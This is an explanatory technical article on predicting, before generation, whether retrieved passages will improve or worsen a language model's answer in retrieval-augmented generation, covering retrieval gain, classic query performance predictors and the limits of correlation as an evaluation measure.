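# Predicting before generation whether retrieved context will help or mislead a language model

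## What is being predicted, and when

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems search for documents related to a question and add them to a language model's prompt, so the model can use them in its answer. Lewis, Perez, Piktus and colleagues introduced the method under that name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). Developers use it because a model on its own can draw only on its training, which ends at some date and leaves gaps.

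Retrieved documents usually improve a language model's answer, but sometimes they lead it to answer wrongly when it would have been correct without them. A system that could predict this could leave the documents out. Since the early 2000s, search researchers have worked on a related problem, estimating the quality of search results without human judgments, which they call query performance prediction (QPP). Several groups have recently tried to apply QPP methods to retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

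### How retrieval-augmented generation works

Before anyone asks a question, a developer gathers a collection of documents, cuts them into passages and stores the passages in an index, which lets a program look them up quickly by content. According to OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide, the company's commercial service by default cuts each file into pieces of 800 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and neighbouring pieces share 400 tokens. For their experiments in *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026) cut a 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 100-word passages with no overlap.

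When a question arrives, the search system, or retriever, uses it as a query and scores each passage by how well it matches. Keyword methods such as BM25 count shared words and give rare words more weight. Semantic methods turn the query and each passage into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when two texts have similar meanings. OpenAI's guide illustrates the difference with the query "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence dating the first lunar landing to July 1969 shares no words with the query, so it scores 0% on keywords, but it scores 65% on meaning. A sentence about eating a moon cake scores 40% on keywords and 28% on meaning.

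The retriever ranks passages by score, and the program copies the top few, called the retrieved context, into the prompt. Dado and colleagues retrieved 100 passages per question and used five. The language model that answers, which researchers call the reader, receives an instruction, the question and these passages, then writes its answer. The scores measure only how closely a passage resembles the query, and the system never checks whether a passage is true or contains the answer.

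Many current systems repeat this loop. Tian, Fang and Ganguly (2025) describe "agentic" RAG, in which the model writes its own queries while it reasons, reads the results and continues. Anthropic's *Web search tool* documentation describes one such product, which typically runs one to three searches for a question about a single fact and can run ten or more for a comparison. Most of the prediction studies examine the simpler case of one search followed by one answer.

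### Retrieval gain

In search research, a document is relevant to a query if it is about what the query asks. Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2025), in *Is Relevance Propagated from Retriever to Generator in RAG?*, point out that question-answering benchmarks often count a passage as relevant only if it contains the correct answer. They distinguish both notions from utility, their term for how much the retrieved passages change the quality of the answer.

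Measuring that change takes two answers from the same model. One is its closed-book answer, which it gives without any retrieved context, and the other is its answer with the context. Researchers grade both against a reference answer. Call the closed-book grade Q₀ and the grade with context Q₁. Retrieval gain compares the two, and two formulas are in common use. The simpler one is a difference:

gain = Q₁ − Q₀

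Dado and colleagues use the logarithm of a ratio:

gain = log [ (Q₁ + ε) / (Q₀ + ε) ]

Here ε is a constant, 10⁻¹², that keeps the ratio defined when an answer scores zero. The logarithmic form came from research on text completion, where Huly, in *Predicting RAG Performance for Text Completion*, tried to predict how much retrieval improves a model's perplexity, a measure of how improbable the model rates a piece of text. A third version, in Tian and colleagues' 2025 paper, divides the difference by Q₀, so it is undefined when the closed-book answer scores zero.

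All of these formulas give a positive number when the context helps and a negative one when it hurts, so for a plain decision to use the context or drop it the choice hardly matters. It matters a good deal when researchers rank questions by how much retrieval helped, as a few invented grades show (with natural logarithms):

| Closed-book grade | Grade with context | Difference | Log ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
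| 0.2 | 0.4 | +0.2 | +0.69 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | +0.2 | +0.29 |
| 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 | +26.9 |
| 0 | 1 | +1 | +27.6 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −27.6 |

The log ratio gives a larger gain for improving a poor answer than for improving a fair one by the same amount, and it diverges as either grade approaches zero. How often grades get that low depends on the grading method. Dado and colleagues use three methods, one of which scores the similarity between answer and reference. Its grades in practice fall between 0.7 and 1, which keeps the log ratio within about 0.36 of zero. Grades from the other two methods span the whole range from 0 to 1 and cluster near the ends. The same answers can therefore have quite different gains under different grading methods.

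Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2026), in *Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, give an example of a retrieved passage making an answer worse. They asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model who had won the most NBA Most Valuable Player awards. Without documents, it correctly answered "Kareem Abdul-Jabbar". They then added a passage that human assessors had judged relevant, containing the words "the award a record six times. He is also the only player". With this passage in the prompt, the model answered incorrectly. The passage is about Abdul-Jabbar but omits his name. It begins mid-sentence, perhaps because the source text was split just after his name.

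They grade answers with F1, which measures word overlap between an answer and the reference. The closed-book answer matches the reference exactly, so Q₀ = 1. A wrong name that shares no word with the right one scores Q₁ = 0. The gain is 0 − 1 = −1, the lowest possible value. If the model had answered only "Kareem" when given the context, its F1 score would have been two thirds and the gain about −0.33.

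Context is misleading if it makes the answer worse than the closed-book answer, regardless of its relevance. A passage can mislead without stating anything false, and passages that state falsehoods can do the same damage. These losses are common enough to matter. On one of Dado and colleagues' three question sets, context made the answer worse (a negative gain) for more than 30% of questions.

### Three different targets

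A prediction about RAG can target the quality of the search result, the quality of the answer that the reader will write with the context, or the gain, meaning whether that answer will beat the closed-book one. The literature's terms make these targets easy to mix up. Query performance prediction traditionally targets the search result. Tian and colleagues (2026) use "generation performance prediction" for predicting answer quality and "retrieval performance prediction" for predicting the gain. The latter term is confusing because a search can go well and still make the answer worse than the closed-book one. In the basketball case, the search result was good by the usual standard, but the answer was bad and the gain was as low as it could be.

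Answer quality and the gain from retrieval can differ even when the retrieved documents don't mislead the model. If someone asks for the capital of France, the model answers correctly with or without documents, so the answer is excellent and the gain is zero. If the question is about an obscure local official, the model might be wrong on its own and half right with a passage, so the answer is mediocre but the gain is large. A good predictor of answer quality has to rank the France question higher, while a good predictor of gain has to rank it lower. A signal that the model will probably be right, such as its confidence, can therefore be useful for predicting answer quality but useless or misleading for predicting gain.

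The right target is answer quality when deciding whether to show a user the answer, search result quality when deciding whether to search again with a better query, and gain when deciding whether to put the passages into the prompt at all. Gain looks like the hardest of the three to predict from retrieval signals. Tian and colleagues found in 2026 that their predictors generally tracked answer quality better than gain, which they thought was because gain depends on how the passages interact with what the model learned in training.

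### Four moments for a prediction

Waiting brings more information and costs more. Dado and colleagues tested predictors at each of four moments:

| Moment | Information available | Already spent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before retrieval | The question, and statistics of the collection, such as how rare each word is | Almost nothing |
| After retrieval | Also the passages and their scores | One search |
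| After the reader has processed the prompt, before it writes | Also the reader's internal activations, and the probabilities it assigns to the words of the context | The search, and one or two passes through the reader |
| After the reader has answered | Also one or two finished answers | The search, and the full cost of writing each answer |

With Anthropic's search tool, Claude makes the choice at the earliest point, before anything is retrieved. According to the documentation, Claude searches when a request depends on current or changing information, such as prices or news, and answers directly when it draws on stable facts, mathematics or creative writing. Anthropic charges $10 per 1,000 searches and bills the results as input, so skipping a search saves one cent plus the cost of processing its results. But Claude can't take account of what the search would have found. In the basketball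 case, nothing in the question could have shown that the passage would lack a name.

After retrieval, a predictor can examine the truncated passage. The passage's score helps little, because the passage closely matches the question. A predictor that compares the text of the question and the passage is more likely to detect that the name is missing, and leaving the passage out at this point still saves the computation of running it through the reader.

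The third moment comes after the language model has processed the prompt and before it writes the first word. A model processes the whole prompt in one pass, then needs a further pass for every token it writes. Between these steps, a program can take measurements on the model, such as how improbable the context is under the model given the question. Tian and colleagues suggest that the passage without the name would stand out on this measure, though they class it simply as a pre-generation signal because they distinguish only between before and after the answer. Dado and colleagues built a predictor specifically for this moment. It runs the language model once on the question alone and once on the question with five passages, estimates the quality of the answer that would follow in each case, and combines the estimates into a predicted gain. Compared with writing out both answers, this cuts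 the computation spent on generated tokens by 82–95%. The method needs access to the model's internal activations, so it can't be used with proprietary models available only through a company's interface.

Once the reader has answered, a predictor can compare the finished answers with each other and with the passages. This is still a prediction because the system doesn't know which answer is correct. If the model alone answers "Kareem Abdul-Jabbar" and the model with the passage gives a different name, the predictor has to choose between them. It has more information than any earlier predictor, but the system must generate both answers first. Dado and colleagues treat their predictor of this kind as a reference point for accuracy and consider it too computationally demanding for practical use.

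### How to read a correlation

To test a predictor, researchers compute its prediction for each question in a set, run the reader with and without context, grade both answers and calculate the real gain. Dado and colleagues did this for 3,600 questions from each of three question sets. Researchers then measure how well the predicted and real gains match using a correlation coefficient, a number from −1 to 1, where 0 means no association.

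Pearson's correlation measures how closely the pairs of predicted and real gains follow a straight line. Spearman's uses the ranks of the values instead, so it measures only whether questions with higher predictions tend to have higher gains. A few extreme values can change Pearson's coefficient a lot and Spearman's much less, which matters for the log ratio because it is prone to extremes. Dado and colleagues report Pearson and found the same relative pattern with Spearman. Tian and colleagues' 2026 paper reports Spearman and defines gain as a difference, so a correlation of 0.20 in one paper and 0.25 in the other does not show that one predictor is better.

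The square of Pearson's correlation is the share of the variance in gains across questions that a straight-line prediction accounts for. A correlation of 0.1 accounts for 1%, 0.3 for 9% and 0.5 for 25%. With Spearman's correlation, the shares refer to ranks. Suppose we pick two questions at random and guess that the one with the higher prediction also has the higher gain. If predictions and gains both followed a bell curve, the guess would be right about 53 times in 100 at a correlation of 0.1, 60 times at 0.3 and 67 times at 0.5, compared with 50 by chance. Real gains cluster near zero with long tails, so these figures are only a rough guide.

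With 3,600 questions, the standard error of a correlation is under 0.02, so a correlation of 0.1 is almost certainly real, though it is almost useless for any single question. One of the test sets in Tian and colleagues' 2025 paper has 43 questions, which gives a standard error of about 0.15, so a correlation of 0.1 there could easily be chance.

Correlation also doesn't measure whether predictions have the right sign. A predictor that always returned the true gain plus 0.5 would have a correlation of 1 with the true gain, but a system that used the context whenever the prediction was positive would use harmful context on every question where the loss was smaller than 0.5.

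## Query performance predictors from information retrieval

Search engines handle some queries well and others badly, and users often can't tell in advance which queries will work. *Predicting the Effectiveness of Queries and Retrieval Systems* (Hauff, 2010) gives the example of the query "jaguar". On August 31, 2009, seven of Yahoo's first ten results for it were about the cars and three were about the animal. The first result about Jaguar, a version of Apple's operating system, was at rank 409. A search engine that detected the ambiguity could have suggested words to add to the query.

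Researchers had several uses in mind for such a detector. If it predicts poor results, the search engine can ask the user to clarify the query, switch to another collection or ranking method, or record that the collection lacks documents on the subject. If it predicts good results, the engine can apply techniques that only work when the first results are relevant.

*Predicting Query Performance* (Cronen-Townsend, Zhou and Croft, 2002) introduced the clarity score, which became the standard early method. Hauff, Hiemstra and de Jong (2008) surveyed 22 predictors that need no search results, and David Carmel and Elad Yom-Tov published the book *Estimating the Query Difficulty for Information Retrieval* in 2010. Carmel also co-wrote the 2026 study of retrieval gain (Dado, Carmel and Kurland).

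These researchers tested their predictors on collections from the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), an annual evaluation that supplies queries and human judgments of which documents are relevant to each. They usually tried to predict average precision (AP). Precision at a given rank is the fraction of documents up to that rank that are relevant. AP is the sum of the precision at each retrieved relevant document's rank, divided by the number of relevant documents in the collection. If the collection has two relevant documents, ranked 1 and 3, AP is (1 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.83. Newer studies also use nDCG@10, which covers only the first ten results, gives more credit to relevant documents near the top, and divides by the score of the best possible ordering.

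### Predictors that need only the query

The simplest pre-retrieval predictors measure how rare the query's words are. If a collection has N documents and df(q) of them contain the word q, the word's inverse document frequency is

IDF(q) = ln [ N / df(q) ]

In a collection of a million documents, a word that occurs in 100 of them has an inverse document frequency (IDF) of 9.2, and a word that occurs in 100,000 has an IDF of 2.3. The predictor is the average or maximum IDF of the query's words. Rare words narrow the search to few documents, which makes ranking easier.

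Zhao, Scholer and Tsegay (2008), in *Effective Pre-retrieval Query Performance Prediction Using Similarity and Variability Evidence*, added two measures. The first, SCQ, measures the similarity between the collection and the query. It also uses cf(q), the total number of times the word occurs in the collection:

SCQ(q) = [1 + ln cf(q)] × ln [1 + N / df(q)]

Suppose two words each occur in 100 of the million documents, one 100 times in total and the other 500 times. They have the same IDF, but SCQ is 52 for the first and 66 for the second. Documents that repeat a word are more likely to be about it, so a high SCQ suggests that the collection covers the subject.

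Their other measure, VAR, is the standard deviation of a word's weight across the documents that contain it:

VAR(q) = √{ [1 / df(q)] × Σ [w(q,d) − w̄(q)]² }

Here w(q,d) is the weight of the word q in document d, and w̄(q) is the average weight. The weight grows with how often the word occurs in the document and how rare it is elsewhere. If "lending" has the same weight in every document that contains it, the word can't help rank them. If the weights differ widely, a few documents will stand out.

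The simplified clarity score (SCS) compares the query with the language of the collection as a whole. For a query of m different words, in a collection of T words in total, it comes to

SCS = log₂(1/m) + (1/m) × Σ log₂ [ T / cf(q) ]

The first term penalizes longer queries, and the second averages word rarity, much like IDF. If the average rarity is 10 bits, a two-word query scores 9 and a four-word query scores 8.

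Because the formulas are similar, the predictors often give similar results. Hauff compared them using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation equal to the share of query pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.3 means that the rankings agree on 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. On 150 queries over news articles, average IDF and simplified clarity had a τ of 0.88, so reporting both adds little.

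All of these predictors treat words one at a time. *Query Difficulty for Digital Libraries* (Hauff, 2009) gives the example "political field". The word "field" is common and has many meanings, so the query looks difficult, though the two words together are clear. Other predictors correct for this by measuring how often the query's words occur in the same documents. But none of these pre-retrieval predictors can reflect the search method, because their values are the same whichever retriever runs the query.

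### Predictors that use the search results

The clarity score starts from the observation that when a search goes well, the top documents tend to be about one subject and share its vocabulary. When it goes badly, they are a mixture, and their vocabulary resembles that of the whole collection. Cronen-Townsend and colleagues first estimate how probable each word w is in text related to the query Q. They average the word probabilities of up to 500 documents that contain at least one query word, weighting each document by how likely its language is to produce the query:

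P(w|Q) = Σ P(w|D) × P(D|Q)

The clarity score then measures how far this distribution is from the distribution of words in the whole collection:

Clarity = Σ P(w|Q) × log₂ [ P(w|Q) / P(w|collection) ]

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary and the result is in bits. A query asking for predictions of changes in the prime lending rate scored 2.85. The largest contribution, 0.416, came from "bank", which is not in the query but is common in the documents the query matches. The query "What adjustments should be made once federal action occurs?" scored 0.37, and its top words included "land" and "hyundai".

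Clarity requires the text of the documents. Another group of predictors needs less computation because it uses only the retriever's scores for the documents. Here s(d) is the score of document d, μ is the mean score of the top k documents, s(C) is the score of the whole collection treated as one long document, and |Q| is the number of words in the query.

Weighted information gain (WIG) measures how far the top documents score above the collection:

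WIG = (1/k) × Σ [ s(d) − s(C) ] / √|Q|

The square root of the query length keeps long queries from looking easier just because their scores sum over more words.

Normalized query commitment (NQC) is the standard deviation of the top scores, divided by the collection score:

NQC = √{ (1/k) × Σ [ s(d) − μ ]² } / |s(C)|

*Entropy-Based Query Performance Prediction for Neural Information Retrieval Systems* (Zendel, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes NQC as based on the idea that low spread in retrieval scores is probably a sign of query drift, in which documents unrelated to what the user wanted dominate the results.

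Score magnitude and variance (SMV) combines the size of the scores with their spread:

SMV = (1/k) × Σ s(d) × |ln [ s(d) / μ ]| / |s(C)|

Another family runs a second ranking and measures how well it agrees with the first. Hauff's 2009 article describes a method called query feedback, which builds a new query from the top documents, searches again and counts how many documents the two lists share. If the lists differ a lot, the original results were probably unfocused. Other versions compare the lists from several search engines, or reorder the same documents with a stronger ranking model and use its list as the reference. A common measure of agreement is rank-biased overlap, which compares the top 1, top 2, top 3 and so on, and gives the most weight to the shortest lists:

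RBO = (1 − p) × Σ pⁱ⁻¹ × (share of documents that the two top-i lists have in common)

With p = 0.9, each position counts 10% less than the one before. High agreement can mean both rankings are right, but two methods with the same weakness will also agree on a bad list.

### A worked example

Suppose two four-word queries each return five passages, and the collection score is 5 for both. The passages score 18, 12, 9, 8 and 8 for query A, and 11, 10.8, 10.7, 10.6 and 10.5 for query B.

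| | Query A | Query B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean score | 11 | 10.72 |
| Standard deviation | 3.79 | 0.17 |
| WIG | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| NQC | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| SMV | 0.67 | 0.03 |

WIG is the mean minus the collection score, divided by √4, which gives (11 − 5) / 2 = 3.0 for A and (10.72 − 5) / 2 = 2.86 for B. NQC is the standard deviation divided by the collection score of 5. The two queries have similar WIG scores, but NQC is more than twenty times as high for A as for B.

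WIG and NQC disagree because WIG depends on the average height of the scores and NQC on the differences between them. One passage stands out for query A. For query B, all five passages score well above the collection's score and none stands out. The collection might contain five good passages on the subject, perhaps the same fact in five encyclopedia articles, or the retriever might have found five passages that share only the query's words. NQC gives a pessimistic prediction in both cases and WIG an optimistic one, and we can't tell from the scores alone which is right.

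If the passage that scored 18 gave the wrong date for an event, it would still match the query's words and score 18, so WIG, NQC and SMV would not change. Clarity would barely change, since one wrong date has little effect on the vocabulary of hundreds of documents. These methods estimate whether the results are on topic, and a false passage can be on topic. This is a serious gap in searches about health, for instance.

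### Embeddings and trained predictors

Keyword retrieval provides a natural score for the whole collection and a fairly predictable range of scores. Embedding-based retrieval lacks these properties, so researchers have developed predictors that use the embeddings. Dense-QPP adds a little random noise to the query's embedding, searches again and compares the two result lists. If this small change alters the results a lot, the original ranking was fragile. Coherence ratios divide the average similarity among the highest-ranked passages by the average similarity among passages lower down the list. A high ratio suggests that the top passages share a subject that the rest don't. It isn't evidence that the passages are accurate, because several passages that repeat the same false claim would be very similar to each other.

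Another approach learns from past queries. *Can QPP Choose the Right Query Variant?* (Arabzadeh, Drozdov and colleagues, 2026) describes Query Space Distance as a leading pre-retrieval method. It uses embeddings to find past queries close to the new one and estimates the new query's performance from theirs, assuming that similar queries perform similarly well.

BERT-QPP fine-tunes BERT to read the query and a top-ranked passage together and estimate ranking quality. Unlike NQC, it can use the meaning of the text. It needs training queries with relevance judgments, and what it learns may not carry over to another retriever or collection.

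The most direct approach is to have a large language model, instead of human assessors, label each retrieved passage relevant or irrelevant, and then compute the retrieval metric from those labels. If the model marks the first and third of five passages relevant, precision over the five is 0.4. Computing nDCG or average precision also requires an estimate of how many relevant passages the search missed, so the model must label passages further down the list. Arabzadeh and colleagues describe such methods as effective but computationally intensive.

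Generated relevance judgments can at best be as informative as the human judgments they replace. Human assessors had judged the truncated basketball passage relevant, so even if a language model had reproduced their labels perfectly, its labels would not have shown that the passage misleads the reader.

### How well they predict ranking quality

Cronen-Townsend and colleagues tested clarity on TREC queries over news and other documents. Across six sets of 50 or 100 queries, its Spearman correlation with average precision ranged from 0.37 to 0.58, compared with 0.29 to 0.47 for average IDF. Clarity was better on most sets, but average IDF came fairly close and takes almost no computation.

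They also ran a harder test with 43 versions of each of 50 requests, 1,804 different queries in all. Clarity had a correlation of 0.39 over the whole set, but among versions of the same request the average was only 0.25, and for some requests it was negative. One request concerned the finances of the telephone company MCI. A program had probably expanded the name to "Multiport Communications Interface", a specific phrase with a high clarity score. The query's average precision was zero because it retrieved documents on another subject. The paper acknowledges that clarity can't detect results that are coherent but on the wrong subject.

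In a later article, Cronen-Townsend, Zhou and Croft extended the method to ranked lists of passages, counting a passage as relevant if it contained the text of the correct answer. This setup is close to the retrieval step in RAG.

Hauff's 2010 dissertation compares the pre-retrieval predictors on three larger and more varied collections. These are her values of Kendall's τ with average precision, for a retriever that ranks documents by how likely their language is to produce the query:

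| Predictor | News articles (150 queries) | Web pages (100 queries) | US government web pages (150 queries) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average IDF | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Maximum IDF | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Simplified clarity | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Maximum SCQ | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Maximum VAR | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.28 |

Query performance is harder to predict on the web collections, and results vary a lot between query sets. On the news collection, maximum SCQ had a τ of 0.18 for one set of 50 queries and 0.47 for another. Some of this difference is sampling error, since the standard error of τ with 50 queries is about 0.1. Hauff wrote that the best methods of the time, including those that use the search results, reached about 0.6.

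These figures are all for older search methods. Modern systems often use a neural reranker, a model that reads the query together with each of the top hundred or so passages and rescores them. Score-based predictors do worse here, partly because neural rankers may give scores within a fixed range, so the spread between them carries less information. Zendel and colleagues proposed replacing the standard deviation with entropy. They convert the scores to probabilities that sum to 1, with the softmax function, and compute

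H = −Σ P(d) × ln P(d)

The entropy is near zero if one document has almost all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln k, if all k documents have equal probability. In the worked example, it would be 0.02 for query A and 1.59 for query B, out of a maximum of 1.61. In their tests on a news collection, entropy was slightly better than the standard deviation for a neural ranker and about as good for a traditional one. It was also much less sensitive to the number of documents included, which has to be tuned for each collection when using the standard deviation.

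### Borrowing evidence from similar queries

Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2026), in *RAQG-QPP*, try to make up for the weakness of neural scores by using other queries. A query is a few words long and says little about what the user wants, so they find or write similar queries and combine the predictions for all of them:

prediction = (1 − λ) × φ(Q) + λ × Σ σ(Q,Q′) φ(Q′) / Σ σ(Q,Q′)

φ is an existing predictor such as NQC, Q′ is a similar query, σ is the rank-biased overlap between the two queries' results, and λ sets how much the similar queries count. If NQC is 0.76 for the query and 0.20 for a single similar one, and λ is 0.5, the combined prediction is 0.48.

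The similar queries come from a log of about 800,000 real Bing queries, each with at least one document known to be relevant. The method first retrieves the queries closest to the new one, then uses the documents relevant to those queries to find more queries. For "how are some sharks warm blooded", the first step found a question about whether snakes are warm-blooded, and the second found one about the predators of whale sharks. The method can use the retrieved queries directly or give them as examples to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which writes new ones.

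The test used 97 queries with four combinations of first-stage retriever and neural reranker. Each cell of the table gives Kendall's τ for average precision over the top 100 passages, then for nDCG@10. The last column is for five generated queries, with one retrieved query as the example in the prompt.

| Retriever and reranker | NQC alone | BERT-QPP | NQC with generated queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
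| BM25, MonoT5 | 0.17 / 0.03 | 0.23 / 0.17 | 0.44 / 0.21 |
| BM25, RankLlama | 0.25 / 0.10 | 0.31 / 0.15 | 0.47 / 0.20 |
| TCT-ColBERT, MonoT5 | 0.12 / 0.01 | 0.32 / 0.22 | 0.25 / 0.00 |
| TCT-ColBERT, RankLlama | 0.25 / 0.10 | 0.27 / 0.07 | 0.33 / 0.06 |

If there were no real relationship, τ over 97 queries would still fall within about ±0.14 of zero 95% of the time. All four of NQC's values for nDCG@10 are within that range, so NQC alone has no detectable relationship with nDCG@10 in any of the four systems. The generated queries help a great deal when BM25, the keyword method, does the first search, but much less when the first search uses embeddings, as with TCT-ColBERT. The nDCG@10 figures are consistently the lower ones, and they matter more for RAG because the reader typically receives only the top few passages.

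Tian and colleagues run the similar queries through BM25 to get predictions for them, even when the system under test is neural. When they used the neural pipeline instead, the τ of their best method with retrieved queries fell from 0.40 to 0.25 for average precision. This suggests that most of the improvement comes from using the similar queries to estimate how difficult the subject is for keyword search, rather than from the neural scores. That estimate also gives some indication of how difficult the subject is for the reranker.

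Results were weaker on newer test queries over a different version of the passage collection. For average precision, NQC had a τ of −0.02 on the 2021 set and 0.15 on the 2022 set, and the best version with generated queries reached 0.29 on both. Generated queries can also drift from the original. For "is caffeine a narcotic", the model wrote a broader question about neurological effects that left out "narcotic", and the prediction got worse.

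### Predicting for a whole collection

A developer choosing how to build an index may want to predict retrieval quality before there are any queries. *Predicting Cross-Domain RAG Retrieval Quality using Von Neumann Graph Entropy* (Carlsson, Barcklow and colleagues, listed at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026) estimates it from the shape of the collection's embeddings. The method takes a small sample of documents and uses a technique called Mapper to group nearby embeddings into overlapping clusters. In the resulting graph, each cluster is a node, and an edge joins two clusters that overlap.

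They then measure the graph's Von Neumann entropy. They scale the eigenvalues of its normalised Laplacian, a matrix that describes the graph's connections, to add up to 1 and apply the entropy formula above. They repeat this as the graph goes from sparsely to densely connected and take the area under the resulting curve. A small area suggests that the collection's subjects are well separated, which should make it easier to retrieve the right documents.

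The area had a Spearman correlation with retrieval quality of −0.68 over 20 conditions with financial filings and −0.47 over 20 with Wikipedia tables. Because the samples are small, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at roughly −0.34 to −0.86 for the filings and −0.03 to −0.76 for the tables. The abstract reports p < 0.01 for the Wikipedia result, but that correlation over 20 conditions corresponds to a p-value of about 0.04. Even if the relationship holds, the method gives one number for a whole collection, so it can help to choose an embedding model or a way of splitting documents, but it can't identify which questions will go wrong.

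### From a correlation to a decision

In the 2000s, the main practical use of QPP was deciding when to expand a query, a problem similar to selective retrieval. Query expansion takes words from the top results of a first search, adds them to the query and searches again. In the studies that Hauff reviews, expansion improved average results by 3% to 40% but made results worse for 20% to 40% of queries. Adding documents to a prompt similarly helps on average but harms a substantial minority of queries.

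Researchers therefore tried to expand only some queries. They reasoned that when the first search goes well, the top documents supply good extra words, and when it goes badly they supply misleading ones. A predictor of search quality should then be able to pick out the queries to expand. The trials gave small and inconsistent gains over expanding every query. These are results from Hauff's review, in mean average precision (MAP), the average of AP over all queries:

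| Trial | Expanding every query | Expanding selectively |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amati and colleagues, best result | 0.252 | 0.256 |
| Cronen-Townsend and colleagues, best result | 0.201 | 0.212 |
| Cronen-Townsend and colleagues, worst result | 0.252 | 0.221 |
| Peng and colleagues, best result | 0.381 | 0.396 |
| Peng and colleagues, worst result | 0.381 | 0.358 |

Hauff asked how accurate a predictor would have to be to decide which queries to expand. She first showed, with an invented set of 18 queries, that correlation is an unreliable guide to whether those decisions will be right. In this set, expansion harms the six worst queries and helps the other twelve. One predicted ranking has a τ of −0.06 but puts the six harmed queries at the bottom, so every decision is right. Another has a τ of 0.53 but leads to the wrong decision for 12 of the 18 queries. This happens because τ counts all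 ranking errors equally, while only errors that move a query across the threshold between the two groups change a decision.

She then ran a simulation, generating 1,000 artificial predictions for each level of τ and applying them to 500 pairs of results, one with expansion and one without. In the best case, where expansion helps exactly the queries that were already doing well, selective expansion needed a τ of 0.40 to 0.50 to win half of the trials against expanding every query, and 0.50 to 0.60 to win three quarters. Most of the pre-retrieval predictors in her tests fell short of this.

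The best case is also unrealistic, since expansion harms some queries that start out well. When she made it harm about 10% of the good queries, the τ needed for success in half the trials rose to between 0.55 and 0.60. At 30%, selective expansion beat expanding everything in fewer than a quarter of the trials, however accurate the prediction was. She also compared the best-case assumption with results from the default expansion settings of Indri, a search toolkit, using eight sets of queries and 16 settings for each. In most runs, between 25% and 45% of the queries that were assumed to improve did not.

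Even a perfect predictor of search quality would often have been little use for deciding whether to expand a query. That decision depended on how much expansion would change the query's result, and the quality of the first search was only a rough indicator of that. Hauff, Azzopardi and colleagues (2010), in *Query Performance Prediction*, also contrasted how researchers evaluate predictors with how effective the predictors are in use.

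Choosing between two search systems required less accurate predictions than selective expansion. In a second simulation, Hauff used predictions to pick the better system for each query. Low to moderate correlations between predicted and actual quality were enough to improve average performance, although statistically significant improvements needed higher ones. In this task the predictor estimates the quality of both systems' results, whereas in selective expansion it estimates only the quality of the results before expansion.

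Arabzadeh and colleagues make a similar criticism of correlation in their 2026 study of choosing among rewordings of a question for RAG. They cite evidence that a predictor's measured accuracy changes with the retriever, the quality measure and the number of results counted. Much the same predictors are now candidates for Tian and colleagues' task of predicting retrieval gain. That gain is measured against the reader's closed-book answer, and none of the scores in this section contain any information about that answer.

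## Theory: what a predictor of retrieval gain would need to know

Predicting retrieval gain requires information about the reader as well as the search results. We can use the definition of gain to work out which information matters most and how well a predictor could do without it.

### Repaired and spoiled answers

Suppose we grade answers only as right (1) or wrong (0). The gain Q₁ − Q₀ is then +1 if the context repairs a wrong closed-book answer, −1 if it spoils a right one, and 0 otherwise. The expected gain is

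E[gain] = P(repaired) − P(spoiled)

Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) measured both rates in *Know Before You Fetch*. In one test, Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, answered about 2,000 questions from the trivia set TriviaQA with and without five Wikipedia passages. The passages corrected 14.7% of the answers and spoiled 13.2%, so accuracy rose only from 54.1% to 55.5%, even though context changed the result for more than a quarter of the questions.

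Only a wrong answer can be repaired and only a right one spoiled. Let k be the share of questions the reader gets right on its own, r the share of its wrong answers that context repairs, and h the share of its right answers that context spoils. Then

E[gain] = (1 − k) × r − k × h

Pandey (2026) applied this formula to small models in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*. For a 7-billion-parameter model, k was 18.5%, r was 8.0% and h was 51.2%, which gives a gain of 6.5 − 9.5 = −3.0 percentage points. Passages guaranteed to contain the answer raised the gain only to +4.2 points. The losses are probably somewhat overstated, because Pandey's exact-match grading counts a correct but wordy answer as wrong.

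The gain can change a lot even if r and h stay the same. Dong and colleagues repeated their TriviaQA test with the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, which got 68.2% right on its own. Their figures imply that context spoiled about 24% of the smaller model's right answers and 23% of the larger model's, and corrected about 32% and 29% of their wrong answers. Yet the gain fell from +1.4 points to −6.6, mostly because the larger model had more right answers to lose. In *MAM-AI* (2026), a study of a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, the loss from adding retrieved text also grew with model size, from 0.01 on the study's quality score at 4 billion parameters to 0.10 at 33 billion.

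### Knowledge, context and following

The rates r and h depend on what the context says and on how far the reader follows it. Together with what the reader already knows, this gives six cases:

| | Context supports the right answer | Context is silent | Context states a false answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reader knows the answer | Zero | Zero, or negative if the reader drops its own answer | Zero, or negative if the reader follows the context |
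| Reader does not know | Positive if the reader uses the passage | About zero | About zero |

Only one of the six cases offers a dependable gain. In *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025) describe it as the case where the model lacks the knowledge, the passage is relevant, and the model can understand and use it. They also found that passages chosen by human annotators sometimes slightly lowered accuracy on questions a model already answered correctly, so the gain in the top left cell is not always exactly zero.

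The zero at the bottom right is misleading for a different reason. A reader that would have abstained without retrieval may give a false answer and cite a source for it when given retrieved context. Right-or-wrong grading scores both responses zero, although the second is more harmful.

To see the effect of following, suppose a reader follows the context on a share f of questions, whatever the context says. Let s be the share of questions with supporting context. The reader repairs f × P(unknown and supported) and spoils f × P(known and unsupported). Questions that are both known and supported drop out of the difference, leaving

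E[gain] = f × (s − k)

This reader gains on average only if the retriever finds the answer more often than the reader answers correctly without retrieval. Following the retrieved context more closely makes the gain or loss larger but can't change its sign.

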